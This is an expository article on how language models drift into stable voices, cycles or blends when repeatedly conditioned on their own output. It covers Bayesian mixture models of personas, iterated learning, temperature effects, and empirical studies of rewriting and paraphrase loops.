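# Mode collapse and mode interpolation when a language model is repeatedly conditioned on its own output

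## What repeated self-conditioning is, and the ways it can end

Repeated self-conditioning means feeding a language model's own output back to it as input many times in a row. The model's weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same, and only the input text changes. This happens when someone repeatedly asks a chatbot to rewrite its last draft, or connects two copies of a chatbot and lets them talk. After enough rounds, the text often settles into one recognisable voice. Noticing this is easier than telling whether the model always ends in that voice, happened to end in it this time, or has arrived at a mixture of several voices.

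### How a model produces text

A language model takes a stretch of text, called its context, and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with the context "So long and thanks for" and a toy vocabulary of four words. The network gives each word a raw score: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of .44, .33, .15 and .08. A program draws one word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context, and runs the network again to get new probabilities, repeating the process to produce longer text.

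Temperature is a number, τ, that divides the scores before softmax. At τ = 1 it has no effect. At 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from .44 to .59, and at 0.1 it reaches .95. At 10 the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between .23 and .27. Near zero the program in effect always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding, so the same context gives the same text every time. At ordinary temperatures two runs from the same opening can differ from the first token.

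The model's training matters too. A base model has learned only to predict text, mostly from the web, and can continue a passage in many voices. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first with examples of instructions and good responses, then with people's preferences between pairs of responses.

### From output to input

Within a single answer, every new token depends on tokens the model has just produced. A loop extends this dependence from one output to the next. Here, "loop" means the whole repeated procedure, which determines what text goes back into the model, what text is dropped, which instruction accompanies the input, and when to stop. A run is one execution of a loop from one starting text and one random seed, the number that fixes the sequence of random draws.

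*Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (Geng, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) defines a loop that is about as simple as possible. Each step receives only a fixed instruction and the previous output. If the model, instruction and decoding method are fixed, the next text is a random draw from a distribution that depends only on the current text, written s⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ ~ T(· | s⁽ᵗ⁾). Other loops keep the whole transcript in the model's context.

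Here is an invented example of the barest kind, in which the instruction each round is "Rewrite this so that it reads better".

| Round | Text |
|---|---|
| 0 | The bus was late this morning, and four people waited at the stop. |
| 1 | The bus was late this morning, and four people stood at the stop, not talking. |
| 3 | The bus was late, as buses are, and four strangers kept a silence they had never agreed on. |
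| 6 | We are all waiting at some stop. The bus is only our name for what does not come. |

Each round changes the text only a little. But once "not talking" is on the page, a phrase about silence becomes more likely, and once the silence has a meaning, an aphorism becomes more likely too. By round 6 the text has a persona, a recognisable combination of voice, attitudes and habits. We will call this wistful persona A. If the model had sampled differently in round 1, the same opening might have led to a cheerful adviser, B: "Bus late again? Here are three great ways to use those ten minutes!"

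Real loops do this as well. In *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, a post on the Alignment Forum, two copies of the same model talk to each other for 30 turns from a seed such as "talk about anything". Where the conversation ends up depends on the model. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT 5.2 drifted into engineering and soon began exchanging numbered revisions of a "Growth Contract" template, though neither had the details to fill it in.

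There is also controlled evidence that the content of a model's earlier output, not just its length, affects what the model writes next. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models keep a running sum over many turns, and replaced the models' past answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect. The paper uses "self-conditioning" only for the effect of past errors on later ones, while here the term covers any case where a model's output is fed back to it. The experiment did not test voice, so its result is only a parallel for changes in voice.

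### Six endings

A mode is a region of high probability in the space of texts a model can produce. Here it usually means the region belonging to one persona. Suppose a model has just two modes, A and B, and someone starts ten runs of the same loop.

The first possibility is preserved diversity, in which each of the ten runs keeps changing tone. The text is wistful for a while, then cheerful, then wistful again.

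In per-run commitment, each run settles on one persona and stays there, but different runs can settle on different personas. For example, six of ten runs might end in persona A and four in persona B, so the model still produces both across runs.

In mode collapse, nine or all ten of the runs end in A. When the model starts with more than two personas, the term also covers runs that all end in the same few. Five runs ending in A and five in B therefore count as per-run commitment if the model started with only those two personas, but as mode collapse if it started with fifty.

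In mode interpolation, runs settle on text that blends the personas. Such a run might stop at: "Late bus? Good. Waiting is the one stop we all share, so here are three ways to enjoy it." This combines B's advice with A's moral, and the mixture holds from round to round. A run that alternates between A and B is not an example of mode interpolation.

One run is not enough to tell per-run commitment from mode collapse, because in both cases the text drifts to A and stays there. The difference is whether the other nine runs also end at A. A second run helps only a little, because if each run had an even chance of either persona, two would agree half the time. Ten would all agree only once in 512 tries. But if each run had an 80 per cent chance of A, all ten would end there about one time in nine, so ten matching runs don't rule out per-run commitment that favours A. Claims that a model "always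 ends up" in some voice need many runs from varied openings. Varied openings matter because an attractor is a state, or a small set of states, that a loop approaches from many starting points and then stays in, and ten runs from the same opening show little about other starting points.

Two further endings concern the wording more than the persona. A run can fall into a short cycle, where a few texts alternate indefinitely. Geng and colleagues asked Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to repeatedly rephrase "We begin with a prologue" under greedy decoding, and it alternated between "We start with a prologue" and the original sentence. If each step depends only on the last output and involves no randomness, then once a text recurs, everything after it must recur too. Over 50 rounds, their greedy runs typically entered such a cycle, or settled on one sentence, within a few steps. Sampling at a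 temperature of 0.7 kept producing new sentences for much longer. When the model rephrased whole paragraphs, exact repeats were uncommon, although single sentences kept reappearing. These results measure repeated wording rather than personas, and a run can write a new paragraph every round without leaving A.

Degenerate repetition is a breakdown within a single output. *Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that begins an article about a lunar crater and then endlessly repeats "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands". To explain why the model doesn't stop, the paper measures how repeating a sentence changes the probability of its tokens. With one earlier copy in the context, more than 90 per cent of the tokens became more probable, and their probability kept rising with each further copy until it levelled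 off near a ceiling. The effect appeared even for strings of random words, and was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, such as those greedy decoding produces.

Repetition is still a problem in models newer than those of 2022. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) tested open reasoning models on problems from a high-school mathematics contest, and all of them fell into repetition at low temperature. Higher temperatures largely removed it. In a self-conditioning loop, one repetitive output can ruin the run because the next round starts from a page of copies. A similarity measure would then show near-perfect convergence, even though the text would have almost no persona left.

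### Where the two terms come from

The term "mode collapse" began with image generation. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into pictures, and a discriminator is trained to distinguish them from real ones. Ian Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) defines mode collapse as the generator mapping many different random inputs to the same output. Complete collapse was rare, but partial collapse was common, with pictures that shared colours and textures or showed the same dog from several sides. Collapse can occur because, against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by producing only the picture that the discriminator rates most likely to be real. *Convergence Problems with Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018) explains that the name comes from a generator covering only some of the modes in its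 data. It does not mean that the output shrinks to the single most probable item.

GANs of that kind could not produce words, because the method needs outputs that vary continuously. The term reached language models through *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, which applied it to OpenAI's text-davinci-002. When asked "Are bugs real?", this model answered almost identically on every try, saying that there is no one answer. In another test, the model continued at temperature zero from replies that had been altered partway through. In several trials it adapted to the change and then returned to the same closing sentence, once word for word. Raising the temperature to 1.4 made little difference, and at 1.9 the text became incoherent before it became varied. The post concludes that the narrowness was not just equivalent to a low temperature, and borrows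 the word "attractor" for the states to which replies kept returning.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) credits Janus, the post's pseudonymous author, with the earliest account of mode collapse in models trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of post-training. The behaviour Janus described was real, but the explanation in the post's original title, that this training caused it, was a guess. Janus later added a correction because several credible sources had reported that OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 by a different but similar method on the same human feedback.

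"Mode collapse" now mostly describes single answers to many prompts, with no loop involved. *Generative AI mode collapse*, a page on gwern.net, defines it as a loss of diversity after post-training that is visible only across many outputs. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) defines it as outputs being more similar to one another, on average, than the texts the model should match are. By that standard, some models are too diverse. Both definitions concern how training changed the weights. Collapse in a loop doesn't change the weights, so a fresh context may immediately restore the lost variety.

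*Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) coined the newer term, "mode interpolation", for diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise from it step by step. Its simplest test replaced images with single numbers and trained a model on 50,000 points in three narrow Gaussian clusters (bell curves). The clusters were centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, so practically nothing lay between them. The trained model still put some of its 100 million samples in the gaps. When the third cluster was moved from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell in the wider gap. More training data also reduced the number of samples in the gaps. With 25 clusters in a square grid, such samples appeared only between nearest neighbours.

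Aithal and colleagues traced interpolation to the score function, the slope of the log-probability, which gives the direction in which the model should move a noisy sample. The true score jumps sharply between two clusters. The network had learned a smoothed version of this jump, so samples settled in the smoothed region between the clusters. When the researchers replaced the learned score with the true one, they saw no interpolation.

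The definition of mode interpolation requires a space in which points can be averaged. If x and y are two plausible samples, the model interpolates when it produces a weighted average, θx + (1 − θ)y, that has practically no probability in the real data. Text has no such averages, since nothing lies 40 per cent of the way from "the" to "your". A language model that picks tokens one by one also doesn't follow a score function, so the smoothing explanation doesn't apply to it. And a passage that is half wistful and half helpful is quite possible in human writing, whereas a value of 1.5 was almost impossible in the training data. For text, the term is therefore an analogy. It means that the output lies between two personas on some measure of what the text is like, without specifying the cause. The definition was already looser in part of the 2024 study, where some image models drew two squares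 although the training pictures never had more than one. The blending in that case took place in the network's internal representation, not in the pixels.

### Embeddings and cosine similarity

To say that a text lies "between" two others, we need to treat texts as points. An embedding represents a text as a vector, or list of numbers, so that similar texts get similar lists. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) begins with a version that only counts neighbouring words. In Wikipedia, "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" 2 times, so its vector is (442, 2). "Strawberry" gets (60, 0) and "digital" gets (5, 1670). These two numbers are enough to separate the fruits from "digital". Present-day embeddings come from neural networks, have hundreds of numbers or more, and can represent a whole page.

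Cosine similarity compares two embeddings by the angle between them. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and cosine distance is 1 minus the similarity. Neither depends on the embeddings' lengths, which is useful here, since "cherry" has far larger counts than "strawberry" only because it occurs more often. With the counts above, the similarity between those two words is above 0.99, while the similarity between "cherry" and "digital" is below 0.01.

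Within-run similarity is how alike the stages of one run are, and cross-run similarity is how alike separate runs are at the same stage. If six of the ten runs have settled on A and four on B, within-run similarity is high in every run, but cross-run similarity is high only between runs that share a persona. If all ten have settled on A, both are high. Both are also high if all ten have settled on the same blend of A and B, so distinguishing that case from a collapse requires comparing the runs with sample texts of each persona.

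## Working out what to expect before running the loop

A short calculation shows how a loop would end if the model's weighting of personas followed probability theory exactly. This result is a baseline for real runs. Without it, a researcher might mistake ten runs that each settle into a voice for a discovery, when the theory already predicts that outcome.

The calculation treats a language model as a mixture of personas, in which the probability of each next word is an average over the personas, with more weight on those that fit the text so far. It needs only this assumption, which is narrower than the theory in *The Persona Selection Model*. There, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue that training on text teaches a model to simulate many characters, real and fictional, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. They are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour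 this explains.

### Two personas and one marker word

The numbers here are invented for illustration. The starting weights, or prior, are 0.6 for the wistful persona A and 0.4 for the cheerful adviser B. In each round the model writes one output, which may contain a marker word, say "silence". A uses the word with probability 0.8 and B with probability 0.3, so the chance of seeing it in the first round is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.60.

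Bayes' rule gives the new weights. It multiplies each persona's weight by the probability that this persona would have produced the output, then divides by the total. If the word appears, A gets 0.48 and B gets 0.12, so A's new weight is 0.48/0.60 = 0.8. If the word is absent, A gets 0.12 and B gets 0.28, so A's weight falls to 0.3. (It is a coincidence of these numbers that 0.8 and 0.3 are also the two personas' probabilities of using the word.)

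The word appears 60 per cent of the time, so the average new weight is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which is its starting value. A quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value is a martingale. The weight has this property because the model's own output adds no outside information. If someone could predict that the next output would favour A, the present weight should already have been higher.

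The average also holds after two rounds, although the individual runs have begun to separate:

| First two outputs | Probability | Weight of A afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Word in both | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Word in one | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Word in neither | 0.22 | 0.11 |

Now suppose the loop keeps its whole transcript. Each appearance of the word multiplies the odds of A by 8/3, and each absence multiplies them by 2/7. After ten outputs, the weight on A is 0.997 if the word appeared in eight of them and 0.004 if it appeared in three. Every run's weight eventually approaches 0 or 1. Because the average across runs must stay at 0.6, about 60 per cent of runs end in A and 40 per cent in B.

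This is per-run commitment without mode collapse, because each run becomes narrower while the range across runs stays the same. The result is the same as if someone drew a persona at random before each run, with a 60 per cent chance of A, and had it write everything. Chance events in the first few rounds take the place of that draw.

Self-reinforcement is one of two normal effects that look like signs of a biased loop. Once the word has appeared, its probability in the next round rises from 0.60 to 0.70, because A has become more likely. So Xu and colleagues' finding that a sentence becomes more probable each time it is repeated does not by itself show a departure from Bayes' rule.

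The other is agreement between runs. If A had started with a weight of 0.95, 95 per cent of runs would end in A. That counts as mode collapse, but the loop would only have revealed the weight the model already gave A.

### Why averaging personas doesn't blend them

In the first round the word has a probability of 0.60, between A's 0.8 and B's 0.3, because it is uncertain which persona is writing. Writing the text removes that uncertainty, so we should not expect a blended text that keeps using the word 60 per cent of the time.

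Over 100 rounds, A would use the word about 80 times and B about 30 times. The weights stay balanced only if the count is close to 56, which is more than five standard deviations from either persona's expected count, so almost no run stays balanced. A run can look balanced early on, as do the 36 per cent of runs with one marker word in two outputs. Stopping a loop after two or three rounds may therefore leave text that resembles a blend.

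A blend can last if the model has learned it as a persona in its own right. If one such persona, C, is a writer who is both wistful and helpful, and its prior is 0.1, about one run in ten will settle on C and stay there. If most runs settle on the same blend, either that blend had a large prior or the mixture account is wrong for that loop.

The account also assumes that one persona writes the whole transcript. A model trained on dialogues and anthologies may give some probability to a change of speaker, so a run could keep switching even with full memory.

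### Sharper choices

The martingale depends on drawing each output with the probability that the mixture gives it. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 instead squares the probabilities of "word" and "no word" and rescales them to add up to one, so 0.60 and 0.40 become about 0.692 and 0.308. If Bayes' rule still uses the original 0.8 and 0.3 to update the weights, the expected weight of A is 0.692 × 0.8 + 0.308 × 0.3, or about 0.646, after one round and about 0.678 after two. The weight of A is no longer a martingale because it drifts predictably upwards.

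Sharpening favours the more probable output, which need not be typical of the heavier persona. If A's weight were 0.45, B would be heavier, but the word would still have a probability of 0.525, so squaring would push the run towards A on average. The drift favours B only when A's weight is below 0.4. Raising the temperature has the opposite effect. At a temperature of 2, the expected weight after the first round is about 0.575.

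Greedy decoding is the extreme case because the program always picks the more probable output. Here that is the word, and picking it raises A's weight to 0.8. This makes the word even more probable, so the program picks it again, and the weight rises to 0.91, then 0.97. Every run ends in A, so the result is complete mode collapse instead of a 60/40 split, even though the model's prior hasn't changed.

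The final voice also exaggerates A, because every output now contains a word that A uses only 80 per cent of the time. With squared probabilities, the word appears in about 94 per cent of outputs once a run has settled on A. Training on human preferences can also sharpen a model's probabilities, so this effect can occur even at a temperature of 1.

### When the loop remembers only its last output

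Many loops keep only the latest draft, so each round starts again from the model's prior, with one output as evidence. Linguists study the same arrangement under the name iterated learning, in which each learner learns a language from examples the previous learner produced, then produces examples for the next.

*Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) analyses a chain of learners who all apply Bayes' rule with the same prior. In the first case, each learner samples a language from the posterior, so a language with a posterior probability of 0.8 is chosen 80 per cent of the time. As the chain grows, the probability that a new learner speaks a given language approaches that language's prior probability, whatever language the chain started with. The proof requires that learners know how each language generates examples, and that the chain can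 get from any language to any other.

Suppose the languages already occur in the prior's proportions. A learner produces examples, and the next learner infers a language from them by sampling. This step leaves the combined distribution of languages and examples unchanged, so the proportions stay the same. If the proportions start out different, each new learner applies the prior again and moves them closer to the prior's.

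The two-persona example shows how fast this can happen. If the last output came from A, the next comes from A with probability 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.70. If the last came from B, the next comes from A with probability 0.45. A run that starts in A therefore has a 70 per cent chance of being in A after one round, 62.5 per cent after two and 60.6 per cent after three. A run that starts in B has a 59.1 per cent chance of being in A after three rounds. Both runs keep switching between A and B and spend about 60 per cent of their rounds in A, so this is a case of preserved diversity.

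A snapshot of a thousand runs at round 50 would therefore show about 600 in A and 400 in B, whether the loop kept its whole transcript or only its last output. Researchers have to follow the same runs over time to tell whether each one has settled into one mode or still produces both.

Even that can mislead if the outputs are long. Suppose each output contains ten sentences, and each sentence independently has the same chance of containing the marker word. One output is then usually enough to identify the persona, so switches are rare. A run in A would stay there for about 20 rounds on average, and a run in B for about 13. Someone who watched for only a dozen rounds would probably report that each run had committed to one persona.

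Griffiths and Kalish showed that the result for the examples also holds if learners average their predictions over languages instead of choosing one. This matters here because a language model's next-word probabilities are closer to an average than to a choice. A rewriting loop still fits the theorem only loosely, because a rewrite copies much of the old text's content, while the theorem assumes that the old output affects the new one only through the persona inferred from it.

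The second case is a maximiser, which always picks the likelier language. In the two-persona example with a prior of 0.6, a maximiser picks A whenever it sees the word and B whenever it doesn't. It spends 60 per cent of its rounds in A, which matches the prior only by coincidence. With a prior of 0.5 or 0.7, it would make the same choices and spend the same share of rounds in A. With a prior of 0.8, A's weight is 0.53 even when the word is absent, so the maximiser always picks A once it has started there. It gets stuck in this way when the prior is above about 0.78.

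The same thing happens in the paper's example, where two languages agree on half of all objects and speakers make mistakes 5 per cent of the time. If the first language has a prior of 0.6, the formulas give it a 60 per cent share among samplers and about 95 per cent among maximisers. The share among maximisers is the same for every prior between 0.5 and 0.95.

A slight preference can therefore grow into near-total dominance. Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths modelled languages that assign each of four meanings to one of four classes in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*. A fully regular language, which puts all the meanings in one class, had a prior probability of 0.0058, compared with 0.0034 for a language that puts every meaning in a different class.

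When maximisers passed on ten examples per generation, with a 5 per cent error rate, these probabilities became 0.145 and 0.00003. The four fully regular languages together rose from about 2 per cent of the prior to 58 per cent of the outcome. With only three examples per generation, they reached 84 per cent. If a language model behaves this way, a persona that dominates the end of a loop may have been only slightly more likely than others at the start, and passing less output from one step to the next may increase the difference.

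### Testing whether models update like this

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property directly. In-context learning means picking up a pattern from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. In the simplest experiment, they showed models 50 flips of a coin that came up heads 30, 50 or 70 per cent of the time. Each model then continued the sequence many times, conditioning on the flips it generated. If the martingale property holds, the average rate of heads should not drift along these continuations. They compared the results with 95 per cent intervals from a Bayesian model that initially treated every coin bias as equally likely.

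The tests covered six models, including Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, with GPT-4 in some of the experiments. Over continuations of 25 flips, most models stayed within the intervals, with GPT-4 the main exception. Departures were more frequent over 100 flips. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model shown except GPT-3.5 clearly departed from the martingale. In a third experiment, the prompt described 80 invented patients, each with or without a symptom and a disease, and both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 departed from the martingale.

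Falck and colleagues point out that small errors add up over a long sequence. If each step had a 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one error in 100 steps would be 63 per cent. So a 60 to 40 split after a long loop is weak evidence that the model's prior was 60 to 40.

Language models' predictions depend on the order of coin flips, which an ideal Bayesian would ignore. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, argue that this doesn't rule out near-Bayesian prediction. They split the prediction error for one ordering of the examples into the error that remains after averaging predictions over orderings and the error that averaging removes. The first part can be small even when the second is not. They also found that models' predictions were closer to Bayesian ones than to the observed frequencies, especially when there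 were few examples. These results offer little reassurance about a single run of a loop, which has only one ordering and keeps its early chance outputs in the context.

A model also conditions on its own text when it reasons. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions and whether a conference should accept a paper. A second model rated the belief expressed at each stage from 0 to 1. The researchers then checked whether the starting belief predicted the direction of later changes. Under the martingale it shouldn't, so the slope of change against starting belief should be zero. The slope was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, so higher starting beliefs tended to be followed by larger upward changes.

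The average slope was 0.037 per step for forecasting and 0.103 for contested opinions. Random error in rating the starting belief would make the slope negative, so it can't explain these positive slopes. Their direction matches the effect of sharpening in the two-persona example, although they measure beliefs about questions rather than voice.

The 2026 follow-up is closer to a self-conditioning loop. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, asked Llama 3.1 8B the same multiple-choice question repeatedly, leaving its earlier answers in the context. They read each option's probability directly from the model and averaged it over many runs. These averages drifted for about the first five answers, then levelled off. Starting the context with five answers the model had given independently greatly reduced the drift.

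A level average across runs is necessary for a martingale but doesn't prove one. The average can stay level even if each run has locked onto a different answer.

The answers a model settles on in a long sequence can be far from those it gives in a fresh context. On a test of everyday knowledge, Llama got 78 per cent right when asked directly, but only 50 per cent when the researchers took its answer from the long sequence. When the sequence started with five independent answers, the score returned to 78 per cent. The added instruction to answer repeatedly may have caused some of the loss.

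*Position* (2026), which argues for Bayesian principles in systems of AI agents, reviews the conflicting findings and suggests that Bayesian behaviour may hold in some settings and not in others, depending on the training data and prompt design. None of the experiments described here tested personas, and all used models from 2025 or earlier. The mixture calculation is best used as a baseline. If runs depart from it, something else is affecting them, perhaps sharpening or induction heads, which are attention circuits that copy earlier patterns.

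### Reading the endpoint as a prior

If a model did sample as the theorem assumes, you could discover its prior by running a loop with short memory and recording where the runs were after many rounds. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried this with GPT-4. For each task they ran 100 chains of 12 rounds at temperature 1. In the coin task, GPT-4 saw ten flips and predicted the number of heads in another 100. A program then simulated ten new flips at the predicted rate and showed them to GPT-4. In another task, the program gave GPT-4 a man's age, and GPT-4 predicted the age at which he would die. The program then drew the next man's age at random from between 1 and that prediction.

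Most of the coin chains ended near 0 or 100 per cent heads. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this as GPT-4's prior about coins, and noted that people had produced similar results. They acknowledged that the method assumes in-context learning is a form of Bayesian inference.

A task about causes and effects gave some independent support. For causes that produce an effect, the recovered prior predicted GPT-4's separate judgements slightly better than a uniform prior did, with a correlation of 0.86 against 0.85. For causes that prevent an effect, its correlation was clearly better, at 0.79 against 0.72, but its average error was slightly larger.

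Chains of coin-flip predictions can end at all heads or all tails without the model holding the strange belief that nearly all coins always land the same way. Cui and Yu (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?*, offer a simpler explanation. Suppose the model has no prior and just copies the observed rate, so that after seven heads in ten flips it predicts 70 in 100. The next ten flips, drawn at that rate, will vary by chance. If they ever come up all heads or all tails, the model predicts the same result from then on. Every chain eventually ends at one of these extremes, and 70 per cent of chains that start with seven heads in ten end at all heads.

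The expected number of heads never changes in this process, so it is a martingale too, and each chain also settles at one extreme. Here the starting text determines what share of chains reaches each extreme, so these two properties are not enough to show that a model has a prior over the endpoints. Voice could drift in the same way. If each rewrite kept the last draft's proportion of wistful sentences, apart from random variation, runs would end up wholly wistful or not wistful at all, even if the model preferred neither.

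Cui and Yu proposed varying the starting point to tell samplers from copiers. A sampler should reach the same distribution from any reasonable start, while a copier's endpoints depend on where it began. They tested six models at a temperature of 1. In the coin task, GPT-4o mini behaved like a copier, with endpoints close to the predicted split. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 70B each reached similar distributions from every start. The two Claude models centred on 50 per cent heads and Llama leaned towards fewer, but none concentrated at the extremes. In the lifespan task, all six models behaved like samplers. The same model can therefore act as a copier in one task and a sampler in another, so choosing tokens at random doesn't guarantee that the answer is also chosen at random.

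The study didn't retest the original GPT-4, so the copying explanation for its coin results is plausible but unproven. GPT-4o's chains ended at nearly 100 per cent heads from every start because the model avoided predicting zero heads, so they could get stuck only at the heads end. This result looks the same as a strong prior, which shows a limit of the test. The maximiser with a prior of 0.8 would also pass, because it always ends in A.

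If a persona loop ends in the same voice from every opening, that voice is an attractor, but its share of the runs can't be read as the model's prior probability for it. If the endings differ between openings, the loop may need more rounds. More rounds gradually make the mix of personas the same across openings if the loop is a slow sampler, but the difference remains if it is a copier, however long the runs continue.

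## Choosing the loop

The same model can settle quickly in one loop and keep changing in another, so a finding about convergence applies to the model and the loop together. *Perturbation Dose Responses in Recursive LLM Loops* (Kaplanski, 2026) divides a loop into a model, which writes the next text, and an update rule, which sets the model's input for the next round. Whoever runs the loop chooses the update rule, as well as the instruction, the model or models, the temperature, the number of rounds and the starting texts.

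### The last output or the whole history

Keeping the whole transcript makes each run more likely to settle into one mode, as in the two-persona calculation. This loop is the natural choice for studying how a chatbot's voice develops over a long conversation, because chat programs also keep the transcript. But a late output may resemble an early one only because the model copied it.

Passing on only the last output tends to preserve diversity if the outputs are short and the model samples them, but it tends to cause mode collapse if the model nearly always picks the most likely continuation. These loops also take less compute to run and are easier to analyse.

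Some loops fall in between, such as Kaplanski's transcript loops, which kept only the latest 12,000 characters. A typical output had about 600 characters, so the starting text dropped out after roughly 20 of the 30 rounds. A persona might then disappear from a run because the text that established it is gone. Anyone building a loop on a commercial chat program should check whether it cuts or summarises old text.

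### The repeated instruction

Instructions differ in how much of the old text the model must keep. When asked to paraphrase, the model must keep the meaning but change the wording. In *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) had eight models paraphrase 1,000 English sentences for 15 rounds, giving the model only the latest version each time. The models included GPT-4o and several from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families.

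The models tended to alternate between two wordings instead of producing new ones. In one run, GPT-4o mini called the filibuster a "safeguard" in round 7, a "protection" in round 8 and a "safeguard" again in round 9, and most of the other changed words switched back too.

Wang and colleagues measured this with edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into another, scaled from 0 to 1. They averaged the distance between each text and the one two rounds earlier, then subtracted the result from 1. Llama 3 70B scored 0.60, GPT-4o 0.81 and Qwen2.5-7B 0.86. A run that had stopped changing would also score 1, so a high score alone doesn't prove that a run alternates. Texts from even rounds resembled one another more than they resembled texts from odd rounds, which is better evidence of alternation.

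The likely reason is that if Y is a good paraphrase of X, then X is a good paraphrase of Y. The model is instructed not to repeat Y, and going back to X is an easy way to comply.

Measurements of perplexity support this. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a model, and a value of 1 means that the model gave every token a probability of 100 per cent. Wang and colleagues calculated the perplexity of each text given the one before it and, in reverse, given the one after it. The forward value soon fell and then levelled off. The reverse value started high, because a person's original sentence is hard to reconstruct from a paraphrase, but it fell to about the same level. For GPT-4o mini on paragraphs, the reported perplexity was 1.19, which corresponds to a typical probability of 84 per cent per token.

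Most attempts to break the cycles failed. The cycles persisted when the researchers picked one of four prompts at random each round, and at temperatures up to 1.5, above which the text became nonsense. Requiring varied vocabulary and sentence structure in the prompt lowered GPT-4o mini's score from 0.80 to 0.67. Editing 5 per cent of the text after every round lowered the score from 0.77 to 0.73 if the edits replaced words with synonyms, and to 0.62 if they swapped words around. When the model also saw the previous paraphrase and had to write something different from both texts, it fell into a longer cycle of three steps.

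However, the experiment's design made cycles more likely. In each round the researchers sampled ten paraphrases and passed on the most probable one, which is a form of sharpening. Passing on one of the ten at random weakened the cycles, with little loss of meaning. The cycles are also changes in wording, and a text can alternate between "safeguard" and "protection" without any change of persona. Paraphrasing therefore favours short cycles and is a poor way of finding which persona a model drifts towards.

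### Looser instructions and the telephone game

In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) compared three instructions: rephrase the text, write a new text inspired by it, or continue it. Each round passed on only the new output, so the "continue" loop dropped the passage it had just continued. The researchers tested six models with each instruction, starting five runs from each of 20 human-written texts, for a total of 1,800 runs of 50 rounds. Programs scored every text for toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length.

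To look for an attractor, they took the runs for one model and one instruction and fitted a straight line that predicts the final score from the initial one:

final = a + b × initial

The slope b measures how much of the difference in score between starting texts remains at the end. The attractor's strength is 1 − |b|. The attractor is strong when b is near zero, because runs then end at about the same average score wherever they began. Its position is the score at which the line predicts no change, which is a/(1 − b).

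For example, suppose a is 0.4 and b is 0.2 for positivity, which runs from −1 to 1. A gloomy text that starts at −0.5 should end at 0.3, and a cheerful one that starts at 0.9 should end at 0.58. The attractor has a strength of 0.8 and lies at 0.5.

"Continue" produced the strongest attractors, followed by "take inspiration" and then "rephrase". The difference in strength between "continue" and "rephrase" was probably between 0.22 and 0.42 (a 95 per cent credible interval). Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, and its scores quickly gathered near zero.

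Perez and colleagues also asked Llama 3 8B to make changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical". Prompts that allowed larger changes produced stronger attractors for every property except length.

The choice of loop can affect voice. One starting text was a furious message to a former friend, full of insults. After 50 rounds of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, it still ended the friendship, but more politely. After 50 rounds of "take inspiration", it had become a sermon on authentic relationships, and after 50 rounds of "continue", a tribute to a dead friend.

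Loose instructions thus favour endings that don't depend on the starting text, but the regression can't show whether those endings are similar to one another. Suppose half the runs end at −0.8 and half at 0.8, whatever their starting text. The slope is then zero, so the method gives an attractor of full strength at 0, where no run ended. Runs that each settled on one of two outcomes would look as if they had all converged on a blend of both. This could happen in practice, because the positivity scores of both Llama 3 models did split into two groups. A plot of the final scores would reveal such a split.

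### Asking for improvement, a reply or a reversal

When a model is repeatedly asked to improve a text, the text can settle within a few rounds. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 abstracts from a machine-learning conference for ten rounds. They counted a run as settled when, for two rounds in a row, the edit distance stayed below 0.02 and the word count changed by less than 3 per cent. Every run settled, after an average of 2.4 rounds at the default temperature and 1.4 at temperature zero.

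These runs did not converge on one another. At temperature zero, the average edit distance for the first revision was only 0.06, so the abstracts settled close to their original wording. The prompt also included instructions to keep any sentence that was already optimal and to avoid unnecessary paraphrasing, which make the model more likely to stop revising. A bare "make this better" prompt leaves the model more room to change the voice.

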